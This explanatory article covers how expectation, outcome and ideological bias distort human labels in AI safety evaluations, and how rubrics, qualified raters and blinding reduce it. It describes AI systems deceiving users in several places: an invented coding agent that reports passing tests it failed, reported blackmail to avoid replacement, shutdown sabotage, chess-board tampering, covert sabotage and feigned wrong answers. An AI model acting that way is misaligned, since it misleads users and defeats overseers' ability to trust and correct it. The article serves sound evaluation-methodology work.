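# Keeping expectations, known outcomes and politics from biasing human ratings in AI safety evaluations

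## What human raters do in AI safety evaluations, and what can sway them

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system behaves in harmful or untrustworthy ways, such as deceiving its users, helping someone build a weapon, or slanting its answers towards one political party. A computer can score some of these tests by checking whether an answer matches a key or a program runs. Many others need a person, called a rater, to read what the system wrote and decide how to label it. Each thing a rater labels is called an item, and it may be a single response, a conversation or the full record of an AI agent's work. The rubric is the set of written definitions and rules for labelling.

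Ideally, a label would depend only on the item and the rubric. But raters may expect a particular result, know how the episode ended, or hold political views relevant to the item. Any of these can change a label, often without the rater noticing.

### One transcript, two possible labels

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, to repair the part of its web shop that charges customers' cards. The agent rewrites some code and runs the shop's 41 automated tests. The output fills several screens, with three failures near the top and "38 passed" on the last line. The agent writes "good, that should be enough to report" in its reasoning, which the user does not see. It then tells the user that all tests pass and that the repair can go live. The rater sees the commands, the output, the reasoning and the final message, and has to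 choose between "deceptive" and "honest mistake".

Raters would hardly disagree that the agent's statement is false, but they could easily disagree about whether the agent was trying to mislead the user or had misread a long output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that deciding this requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Such claims are difficult to establish, and for current models there may be no definite answer. In one example, from the model honesty test MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as a novel would. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and his co-authors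 doubt that the model took the scene as real. In another example, a user told Google's smaller Gemma model that a correct answer to a virology question would help to make a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

A rubric can leave raters less room to disagree. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, uses a rubric under which an item counts as deception only when the evidence clearly separates it from a plausible innocent explanation, so a false statement is not automatically deceptive. The web-shop agent's behavior probably doesn't count as deception under that rule, but a rater still has to decide what "clearly" means for the line about having enough to report.

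Raters' labels determine the failure rate that the evaluator publishes. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are deceptive. Raters catch all 20, but they also mislabel 3% of the 980 honest ones as deceptive, which adds 29. The evaluator then reports a deception rate of 4.9% when the true figure is 2%. Because serious misconduct is usually rare, even a low false-positive rate can account for most of the cases in a report.

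The other is the reference label, the final label that researchers treat as correct when they check an automated grader, a language model that does the rater's job at scale. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts to make such checks. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and labelled 1,014 as benign and 1,676 as containing some suspect behaviour, such as evading a task's constraints or underperforming on purpose. METR had prompted the agent to misbehave in most of the suspect transcripts, so the reviewers had less to decide than they would with unprompted misconduct. On the reviewed set, the best automated monitors caught 80% to 90% of the suspect transcripts and raised false alarms on 5% of the benign ones. METR presumed the other 8,229 transcripts were benign without fully reviewing them. It expects 6% of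 those labels, or about 490, to be wrong, and it excluded all 8,229 transcripts when it scored the monitors.

That caution makes sense, because a grader's score measures its agreement with the people who made the reference labels. If 6% of those labels are wrong, a grader that labels every item correctly will score 94%, while one that has learned to repeat the raters' mistakes can score 100%.

### Random error and bias

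Raters' mistakes can be random or biased. Random errors don't consistently lean one way. For example, one rater might skip three failed tests because it is late in the day, while another might misread an ordinary phrase as sinister. Bias is error that leans the same way across many items or raters.

Adding raters, the usual remedy, reduces random error but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose raters score how deceptive an item is from 0 to 100, and each score is the true value plus a shared bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of *n* raters' scores is then √(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*). With *b* = 10 and *σ* = 20, this error is about 22 points for one rater, 14 for four, 11 for twenty-five and 10.2 for a hundred. It can't fall below 10 however many raters are added, because the shared bias remains.

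With yes-or-no labels and a majority vote, adding raters can make the result more likely to be wrong. Suppose the web-shop transcript records an honest mistake, and each rater has a 30% chance of calling it deceptive, or 60% when a shared bias raises that chance. The table gives the chance that most raters call it deceptive in each case, assuming their errors are independent apart from the shared bias.

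| Number of raters | Wrong majority if each errs 30% of the time | Wrong majority if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

In the right-hand column, the larger panel is both more confident and more often wrong. Evaluators could not detect this problem from the raters' votes alone, because a panel of 25 that mostly agrees looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

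### Three biases applied to the same transcript

Expectation bias is a shift in ratings towards the result that the rater expects or hopes for. Medical researchers call it observer bias. Suppose the file name identifies the web-shop agent as a model with a reputation for scheming, and the rater belongs to a team whose study predicts more scheming. To that rater, "That should be enough to report" looks like a decision to hide the failures. A rater who works for the company that built the model may find the same words innocent. The model's name is a cue, which is information that can sway a rating even though the rubric gives it no weight.

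Outcome bias means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. The false report looks more culpable to a rater who reads that the shop charged 2,000 customers twice the next day than to one who reads that a colleague spotted the failed tests before release. Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments that changed only the outcome. The agent wrote its message before either outcome, and neither shows whether it meant to mislead. A rubric may include a separate question about how much damage followed, and the outcome is proper evidence for answering it.

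Ideological bias is a shift in ratings caused by the rater's political or moral commitments when the rubric does not call for them. If the web shop sold merchandise for a political party, but the code, tests and final message stayed the same, raters who support the party might see the shop as the victim of a deception, while opponents might see only a minor slip.

A larger panel helps less when its members share the same bias. Supporters and opponents of the party are biased in opposite directions, so a panel balanced between them cancels some of the distortion. But colleagues on a research project tend to share its hypothesis, and raters who have all read the note about double charges know the same outcome, whatever their politics.

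### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming may already suffer from something like expectation bias. A system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

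Allen and Beatrix Gardner reported that they raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and admirers thought she had invented a new compound. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of the gorilla Koko, announced in 1978 that language was no longer unique to humans. These researchers watched the animals, interpreted the signs themselves and recorded the feats that impressed them most. They did not calculate how often such combinations would occur by chance.

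Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was at first enthusiastic about this research. He documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the signs and reviewed the videos. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim, without realising it, to make whichever signs suited the moment. One "sentence" of 16 signs consisted of repeated demands for an orange, with little or no syntax. His findings ended the research, and funders withdrew after he published them. Summerfield and colleagues liken the prompting to the case of Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to a cue his trainer gave unknowingly.

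This history contains two separate faults, and only one is a fault of rating. Anyone could count Clever Hans's taps correctly, but the problem was what caused him to tap. With "water bird", the observer may be at fault, since an animal that sees water and a bird might sign one and then the other without meaning a compound. In AI evaluations, a prompt that steers a model into misconduct resembles the Clever Hans case, while a rater who reads a strategy into a clumsy sentence resembles the "water bird" case. Hiding the hypothesis from raters can help with the rater's error but doesn't correct the prompt.

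Summerfield and colleagues complain that the scheming literature relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and has weak theory, and that researchers overinterpret their findings. In a well-known test, a model that faced replacement blackmailed an employee over an affair, but the researchers had written the scenario to close off other ways of reaching the model's goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing a model that wavers between shutting down and finishing its task with one that wavers between recommending two desserts. Only the first sounds menacing, although the conflict of instructions has the same form. Even impartial raters cannot correct for a study designed without such a control.

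Critics object to anecdotes partly because they are selective. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who retold the story seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

When weak theory leaves scheming undefined, raters must rely on their own impressions, and their expectations can influence the ratings most. Summerfield and colleagues point to a study in which models played chess against a strong engine. They accept that OpenAI's o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the state of the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included moves that were merely unexpected, because the model might be trying to confuse the engine. A rater who applies that definition can overinterpret a bad move as attempted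 deception.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a close-knit community that considers very powerful AI a near-term possibility and sincerely fears it. Such a group risks reading its fears into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues infer this risk from who does the research. They did not give the transcripts to neutral raters and count how many labels changed, so their argument is a good reason to look for expectation bias but not an estimate of its size. The Terrace story is stronger evidence of this bias because he went back to the recordings and checked.

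### Whether one real failure is enough

Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic and took part in several of the criticized studies, agreed with much of this but disputed that every study needs controls. He thinks it depends on the research question. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, since instructions can produce almost any tendency. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of a sophisticated act, provided that the act is as sophisticated as it looks. Red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail, needs controls least, because it tests the claim that the model always behaves as its developer specified, and one violation refutes that claim. Hubinger counts the blackmail study as red-teaming and says that its authors were open about the artificial setting.

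The logic is sound as far as controls go, because a counterexample refutes a universal claim however contrived the circumstances, so long as the claim covers them. But someone must still decide that the transcript shows a violation, and red-teaming depends unusually heavily on that decision. Suppose a red team collects 10,000 transcripts from a model that never deceives anyone, and its reviewers wrongly see deception in 1% of them. The team will have about 100 apparent counterexamples and will naturally publish the most striking. An estimated rate can still be roughly right despite a few wrong labels, but a claim based on one transcript loses its support if that transcript is mislabeled.

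The risk of bias depends on the kind of failure. A rater's hopes have little effect on judging whether a model overwrote the file that stores the chess position, because the log shows whether it did. But if the alleged failure is an intention, as in the web shop, the rating depends almost entirely on the rater. Hubinger's defence therefore works well for violations that anyone can verify from the record, but much less well for deception.

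Some evaluators already check each alleged failure by hand. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old evaluation data for cases in which agents had cheated on their tasks, and had people validate every instance of successful cheating that it reported. It warned that the search could still have missed some. This kind of review is better at catching false accusations than missed cases, because reviewers see only what the search flagged. Another weakness is that reviewers who know a tool has flagged a transcript have a reason to expect cheating in it.

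Hubinger also defended using words such as "deceive". He argued that models play characters, and that it is reasonable to describe a character's beliefs and desires, especially those of the helpful assistant that most users meet. If he is right, raters can reasonably look for intent, but they still need to know what evidence would establish it.

### The demand for stronger evidence

That question is central to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich paper on research that describes AI models' faults in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. The paper separates three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim states that a model does a certain thing at a certain rate, in a given setting and with a given scoring method. A functional claim states that the behaviour has harmful effects in plausible use. A causal claim states why the behaviour occurs, and supporting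 it requires experiments that change the supposed cause and test rival explanations. A rater who reads the web-shop transcript can support the behavioural claim that the agent reported success after failed tests. Calling the agent "deceptive", if that means it intended to mislead, is a causal claim, which one reading of one transcript seldom supports.

Separating what a model did from the motive a label attaches to it has already changed how researchers read one prominent result. A study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently out of self-preservation. The sabotage did happen, but later investigators, whose work Gupta and colleagues cite, traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task.

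Both groups of critics address the objection that catastrophic risks justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that adjusting how one reads the evidence to the size of the stakes invites groupthink. Gupta and colleagues accept that preliminary findings can justify monitoring and further investigation, and ask only that researchers not describe uncertain findings as settled. An evaluator who would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one real deception can write that preference into the rubric, so that every rater applies it and every reader can see it. If the preference is left unwritten, each rater will apply it to a different degree.

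Using automated graders does not avoid these problems. Gupta and colleagues took answers from models that had begun to misbehave broadly after narrow additional training, and scored the same answers with several configurations of automated grader. The share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A spread that wide could easily account for the difference between two models scored at 5% and 8% by different teams, though it would not overturn a finding that misconduct rose from zero to 40%. Gupta and colleagues also noted that many studies of this behaviour use prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful", which could bias a grader roughly as knowing the hypothesis biases a person.

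Gupta and colleagues recommend that humans score subtle behaviour, with a documented measure of how far the raters agree, rather than leaving the grading to language models alone. Their own audit shows that high agreement does not by itself guarantee reliable labels. DeceptionBench's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters on their test of deceptive behaviour, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to settle the label.

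## Writing the rubric and choosing raters able to apply it

The first safeguard against bias is a rubric that defines labels such as "deceptive", so that raters don't have to decide for themselves what they mean. Ape-language researchers had no such definitions. According to Summerfield and colleagues, they judged success by a "know-it-when-you-see-it" standard and hadn't set out what a more mundane explanation of the apes' signs would look like.

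Evaluators can close most of these gaps before anyone rates an item by defining the behaviour, listing the innocent explanations for it, and giving every kind of response its own category. They then try the rubric on a pilot batch, revise it on a separate tuning set, and freeze the rubric and the analysis plan before they see the main labels.

### Defining the behaviour and its innocent explanations

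A usable definition refers to things a rater can find in the record. Summerfield and colleagues hold that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone with false information while privately holding an accurate picture of the facts. Raters can't observe that private picture directly, so the rubric has to name what counts as evidence of it. For the web-shop agent, which reported that all tests had passed when three had failed, the evidence might be a line of reasoning that mentions the three failures or a command that strips them from the output, but not the line "good, that should be enough to report".

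Next, the rubric lists innocent explanations for the behaviour. The web-shop agent may have misread a long output, or the user may have told it earlier to ignore those three tests. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which a model, acting as an assistant at an electric-vehicle company, wrote favourable comments about the company on request. During an audit, the model didn't mention this when asked to report any unethical requests. The researchers called the omission spontaneous deception, but the model may not have regarded the request as unethical. In another study, models answered questions on hazardous subjects wrongly after researchers instructed them to. The researchers took this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but the models could also have just been following instructions. A rubric can turn each explanation into a question that the rater answers before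 choosing "deceptive", such as whether anyone had asked the model to act this way.

The chess study defined a "hack" broadly, counting unexpected moves as well as tampering with the board, so its hack rate partly measures how badly a model plays. Suppose two models each tamper with the board in 8 of 100 games. The stronger player makes an unexpected but legal move in 5 other games, and the weaker player does so in 40. Under the broad definition, the stronger player hacks in 13% of games and the weaker player in 48%, although they tamper equally often.

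A better rubric for these games would have separate labels for tampering with the position, trying to tamper with it and failing, and making a poor legal move. Normally, only the first two would count as hacks. A poor move could also count if the model's reasoning included a stated aim of confusing the engine, but that rule would have to be in the rubric in advance.

### A category for every kind of response

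A rubric that lacks a category can miss a lot of behavior, as a team that ran scheming tests in 2026 discovered. The researchers gave AI agents tasks on an isolated computer. In one condition, an agent kept its own goal but learned that its operators were about to deploy a harmful agent alongside it. A detector searched each run for covert action, such as secretly sabotaging the other agent. It found covert action in 12% of runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which made the model look almost indifferent to the harm.

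The team then built a classifier with three labels. "Covert" meant secret sabotage, "transparent" meant open objection, such as advising against the deployment in its report, and "none" meant no response. With these labels, Opus responded in 100% of runs, openly in 88% and covertly in 12%. The table compares the two measures for all six models the team tested.

| Model | Runs | Covert action, according to the detector | Any response, covert or open |
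|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% |

The detector was accurate about Opus's covert actions, but the team mistakenly treated the rate of covert action as a measure of whether a model responded at all. They therefore concluded that Minimax-M3 did nothing and nearly removed it from the study. A yes-or-no label for "responded" would have caused the opposite problem by grouping a model that raises its concern openly with one that commits sabotage.

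The same team also had a false alarm, in which OpenAI's o1 seemed to misbehave far more when it believed nobody was watching. In some scenarios, the detector checked an output file that started out empty, and it recorded a violation on the model's first turn, when the model had only read files. One flagged turn was enough to flag the whole run. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and o1's apparent scheming fell to zero once the researchers corrected the error.

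If human raters label a run deceptive whenever any step looks deceptive, an agent that misstates a result and corrects itself a minute later gets the same label as one that never corrects it. The rubric therefore has to specify whether raters are labelling a step, the final message or the whole run, and whether a later correction changes the label.

For the web-shop agent, a rubric along these lines might have six labels.

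| What the rater finds | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the three failed tests | Accurate |
| The agent says that it did not check all the results | Open about the gap |
| The report is false, and the reasoning or commands show that the agent had registered the failures | Deceptive |
| The report is false, and the reasoning shows that the agent misread the output | Honest mistake |
| The report is false, and the record reasonably supports either reading | Unresolved |
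| The rater does not know enough about software tests to tell | Abstain |

The original transcript belongs under "unresolved". A rater with only "deceptive" and "honest mistake" to choose from would have had to guess.

### When one rater finds two labels reasonable

A single rater can consider more than one label correct for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They compare forced choice, where the rater picks one option, with what they call response-set elicitation, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

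Suppose ten raters read the web-shop transcript. Three accept only "deceptive", three accept only "honest mistake", and four find both reasonable. If all ten must choose one label, the vote is 7 to 3 for "honest mistake" when the four undecided raters give the agent the benefit of the doubt, and 7 to 3 for "deceptive" when they lean towards suspicion. The raters find the same labels reasonable in both cases, and an evaluator who sees only the votes cannot tell whether four raters were undecided or all ten were certain.

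Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is lost even if raters never make careless errors. Forced choices show which labels raters find acceptable only if each possible set of acceptable labels has its own option. With two labels there are three such sets (yes, no, or both), so adding "maybe" solves the problem as long as raters choose it whenever they accept both answers. With three labels there are seven sets, so it is simpler to let raters tick every label they accept.

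The extra option can also save money. Guerdan and colleagues simulated selecting automated graders by comparing them with human labels. When raters could choose any set of answers, one human rating per item led to grader selections as good as those from three forced-choice ratings. Forced choice also understated how common the property of interest was in these simulations.

Guerdan and colleagues also applied the method to online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the available answers combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If 30% would have, the automated grader that scores best on the usual measure of agreement makes the same decision as the human panel on 55% of comments, while another grader does so on 84%. The selected grader is about 34%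 worse in relative terms. If none would have, the best of the five graders also scores best on the usual measure. Evaluators who have only forced-choice data cannot tell which assumption is right.

Indeterminacy also makes ratings easier to bias. A rater who finds both labels reasonable is easily swayed, and a model's bad reputation may be enough. If it sways all four undecided raters in the example toward "deceptive", the count of "deceptive" labels rises from three to seven without anyone choosing a label they consider wrong. A third option lets these raters record that they are undecided. Some raters may overuse it to avoid hard decisions. Evaluators can check for this in the pilot by comparing how often each rater chooses it.

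### Piloting the rubric and then freezing it

The scheming team concluded that reading ten transcripts by hand at the start would have exposed both of its errors. Such a pilot works best if several people label the same items and then review every disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy.

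Some raters misunderstand the task. Many safety datasets contain a user's request and a model's reply but only one label, and a rater may mark a harmless refusal "unsafe" because the request was vile. Better training and quality checks can fix that. In other cases the rubric is ambiguous. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so the rubric's writers need to decide and write the answer down. Raters may also hold different values. More training won't remove that difference, and the evaluators have to deliberate about whose view the label should represent. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides which of these problems occurred.

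The categories overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clearing up an ambiguity often means taking a side on values. Asking raters to explain their labels helps only to a limited extent, because it takes time and people often rationalise their decisions afterwards. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a simple model on each rater's past labels to predict which features of a text lead that rater to call it unsafe. In a test with language models as raters, the method predicted more than 80% of the labels. A small evaluation will seldom have enough labels for this and will have to rely on a discussion of the pilot items.

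After the pilot, evaluators revise the rubric on the tuning set until it stops giving unexpected results. They then need new items to test it, because a rubric adjusted to fit certain transcripts will work well on those. The scheming team revised its classifier's rubric three times on a tuning set, then compared the classifier with human labels on 35 new transcripts. The classifier matched every label, for a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1.00.

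That result is weaker than it looks. A classifier that gets 8% of transcripts wrong would still label 35 in a row correctly about one time in twenty. The finding about Opus depends on open objections, which only nine of the 35 transcripts contained, and a classifier that misses 28% of those would still get all nine right about one time in twenty. One person labelled all 35, so the perfect score shows only that the classifier reproduced that person's reading of the rubric. A second rater might have set a higher bar for what counts as an objection. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole difference between 12% and 100%, but they are a reason to distrust the exact figure of 100%.

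Once the rubric works, the evaluators freeze it and the analysis plan. Suppose raters review 200 transcripts and label 12 deceptive, 24 unresolved and 150 honest, and abstain on the other 14. If the evaluators count only the clear cases as deceptive, the deception rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. If they also count the unresolved cases and drop the abstentions, it is 36 out of 186, or 19%. Either rule is defensible, but a team that chooses after seeing the labels can choose the rate it hoped for, perhaps without realising it. Careful raters can't prevent this expectation bias because it operates at the level of the whole study.

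The plan should therefore state which labels count as failures, how to treat unresolved items and abstentions, which runs the team will exclude, and which comparison is the main one. Exclusions need particular care. When the scheming team dropped runs that ran out of time, only 11 remained for DeepSeek-R1 in the condition with the harmful second agent, and the slow runs it dropped may differ from the fast ones it kept. Summerfield and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan with a public registry before collecting data. If the team later finds a serious flaw in the rubric, it can still correct the flaw, relabel every item under the new version and publish both results.

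### Why two panels of clinicians agreed to such different degrees

Even with a finished rubric, ratings depend on who applies it. Two studies of AI mental-health advice both used qualified clinicians but reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether such experts can agree.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about psychosis, suicide and self-harm.

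In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety evaluation for chatbots that talk with people at risk of suicide. The clinicians' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 75% of cases, all three clinicians rating a conversation gave the same rating.

Comparing 0.087 or 0.295 with 0.77 exaggerates the contrast, because an intraclass correlation and an alpha are different statistics. Jafari and colleagues also calculated a pooled alpha of 0.147. That is still far below 0.77, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

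| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialities and outlooks | 6 psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, with 3 rating each conversation |
| Items | 360 single replies on problems from suicide to ADHD | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, all testing the response to suicide risk |
| Rubric | 8 qualities, each scored from 1 to 5 | 30 specific criteria, which determine one of 4 ratings on each of 5 dimensions |
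| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after each batch of 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Differences in the items may explain some of the gap. Agreement statistics tend to be low when items are similar, because disagreements between raters are then large relative to the differences between items. The VERA-MH ratings were well spread, with 31% "best practice", 34% "suboptimal", 24% "high potential for harm" and the rest "not relevant". The psychiatrists' average scores ranged only from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and individual scores typically differed from the panel's average by only about half a point. The psychiatrists also had less information. One said that raters had to imagine who was receiving each reply, and that two raters might imagine different people.

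But the psychiatrists' largest disagreement was not a statistical artefact. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies 2 out of 5 for respecting the boundaries of an AI system, including 96% of the replies that a colleague had given a 4. Interviews revealed that the two disagreed because the strict rater gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy.

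Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect coherent clinical philosophies, which better measurement cannot resolve. The interviews support the first claim, but the second goes too far. The VERA-MH rubric has a written rule on this question, which classes a chatbot as "suboptimal" if it fails to disclose or remind the user that it is an AI. A psychiatrist who considers that rule too strict can still apply it. Writing the rule down moves the argument about values from hundreds of individual ratings to one sentence that outsiders can read and criticise, though it doesn't prove that the rule is right.

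The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the raters were probably giving one overall impression of risk twice. The paper also states that 5 was the best score on every quality, but elsewhere it interprets high scores on the harm scales as greater harm. A pilot of the rubric should catch both problems.

Specific criteria have drawbacks too. Under the VERA-MH rubric, the most severe failing determines the rating, so two raters who differ on a single item can place the same conversation in the top and bottom categories. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of the 229 cases in which two clinicians differed.

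The researchers' interests and choice of raters also bear on the comparison. Bentley and colleagues all worked for and held equity in Spring Health, which developed the VERA-MH evaluation, paid for the study and employed the raters. They acknowledge that a shared culture and shared risk guidelines may have inflated agreement. Jafari and colleagues were not validating their own product, but they argue for training methods that preserve disagreement, and they deliberately picked psychiatrists with different outlooks, which made disagreement more likely.

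The rubric is the most plausible single cause of the gap, since the psychiatrists disagreed most about a rule that is stated explicitly in the VERA-MH rubric. Nobody can say how much of the gap it explains, because the items, the training and the raters also changed. A direct test would be to have clinicians from other organisations use the VERA-MH form, as Bentley and colleagues propose, and to compare their agreement with that of similar clinicians who score the same conversations from 1 to 5.

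### What non-experts miss in biology answers

Specialists are expensive, and evaluators often ask whether educated laypeople with a good rubric could replace them. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, using 48 answers from a language model to specialised biology questions. Each question had 1 to 22 criteria, and an answer earned a point for each one it met. Three biologists with doctorates had already scored the answers. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology then applied the same rubric, as did several automated graders.

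The research assistants' scores differed from the experts' average by 18.7% of the scale, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differed by 12.0%. On a question with ten criteria, that is an error of nearly two points for the research assistants and a little over one for the model. Each assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents.

These figures don't establish that the model is the better rater. After Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. With so few raters, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, so it can't show that the two are equally good either. The report is also unclear about outside help, because the main text says the instructions discouraged web searches, while an appendix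 says the researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged using the internet or AI tools. If the assistants consulted a chatbot, the comparison was partly between two AI systems.

The average error also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the non-experts made. They might have credited an answer for using the right term in a procedure that would fail, or refused credit because a correct answer used an unfamiliar synonym. An answer loses one point whether it misses a trivial detail or the step on which the whole procedure depends, although only the latter matters much to someone assessing danger. The assistants entered a 0 or 1 for every criterion, so it should be possible to break down the errors by type. Dev and colleagues withheld the data because the biology is sensitive, but evaluators can do the same analysis privately and send the criteria that laypeople get wrong to specialists.

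Dev and colleagues recommend replacing non-experts with automated graders or using both. That is reasonable for these biology answers, given the difference in cost. But this doesn't mean a model can replace the biologists, because Dev and colleagues used the biologists' scores as the standard of correctness for judging everyone else.

### Qualifying the raters

A qualifying test is better evidence that someone can apply a particular rubric than a degree or a job title. The test consists of items whose correct labels the evaluators already know. For factual questions, specialists can agree on the labels in advance. For deception, evaluators can use transcripts in which they instructed the model to mislead, as METR did for most of its suspect transcripts, although instructed deception is probably easier to recognise than unprompted deception. The test should exclude items on which the specialists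 disagree, except to check whether candidates use the "unresolved" label.

The test needs to be long enough to tell good candidates from poor ones. Suppose the pass mark is 85%. On a 20-item test, a candidate who is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, and one who is right only 70% of the time has an 11% chance. With 40 items, the first candidate's chance rises to 90% and the second's falls to 2%.

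A rater can still reach a single overall pass mark without recognising any dangerous answers. If 36 of the 40 items are harmless, someone who labels everything harmless scores 90%. The test should therefore contain plenty of items in each important category, with a separate pass mark for each.

Qualified raters' judgments may also drift as they get tired or develop habits. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and found little change, with a cumulative alpha of 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 after the last. Dev and colleagues put no hidden check items among the biology answers, so they had no direct way to notice when a rater's attention slipped. Evaluators can mix in a few items with known labels to detect such lapses, and state in the analysis plan how they will treat the work of a rater who fails them.

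Even good raters will be given some items they don't know enough to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect", or "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder, which suggests that they used the option as intended. Seven of the nine automated graders abstained in no more than 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. Evaluators therefore can't rely on automated graders to flag the items that need a specialist.

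If evaluators ignore abstentions, an item on which three of five raters abstain gets its label from the two who felt confident, and they may not be competent to judge it. The rubric can require a minimum number of votes, not counting abstentions, and have any item that falls short referred to someone with the right background. It should also keep "abstain" separate from "unresolved", since a better-qualified rater can settle an item marked "abstain" but probably not one marked "unresolved".

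The background a rater needs depends on what they are asked to judge as well as on the subject. A chatbot's answer about a new vaccine could be inaccurate, dangerous or politically slanted, and raters need different knowledge to judge each.

| Question for the rater | Knowledge it takes | Possible test items |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer accurate? | The science of the subject | Answers into which specialists have inserted errors |
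| Is the answer dangerous? | The science, what is already public, and which practical obstacles would stop a user | Answers that specialists have sorted by whether they would help someone do harm |
| Is the answer slanted? | The main positions in the debate and the best arguments for each | Balanced answers, and copies from which the evaluators have removed one side's strongest argument |

An immunologist may judge a vaccine's effects very well without knowing the arguments about mandates. Whether expertise protects raters from their own political bias is a separate question.

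Some questions may be beyond even the most expert raters available. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and a meta-analysis cited in the paper found clinical judgement only marginally better than chance. Psychiatrists' training may therefore not equip them to predict how likely a chatbot's reply is to lead to harm. They can more reliably judge whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and gave the user a crisis line. A rubric can cover those actions and leave their link to later harm to research on outcomes.

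## Hiding the model, the condition and the hypothesis from raters

Even a qualified rater with a frozen rubric has to make close calls, and may lean towards the result they expect on those. Blinding reduces this risk by withholding facts about the study, such as which model wrote a transcript or what the researchers hope to find. In a related step called masking, evaluators remove or replace a cue in the item itself. For example, if the web-shop agent introduces itself by name, they can change the name to "[model]".

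### What to hide and how

In an evaluation that compares models, raters can learn at least five facts that should not affect their labels. One is the experimental condition, which is the version of the test the model took (for example, with or without a warning that someone was monitoring it).

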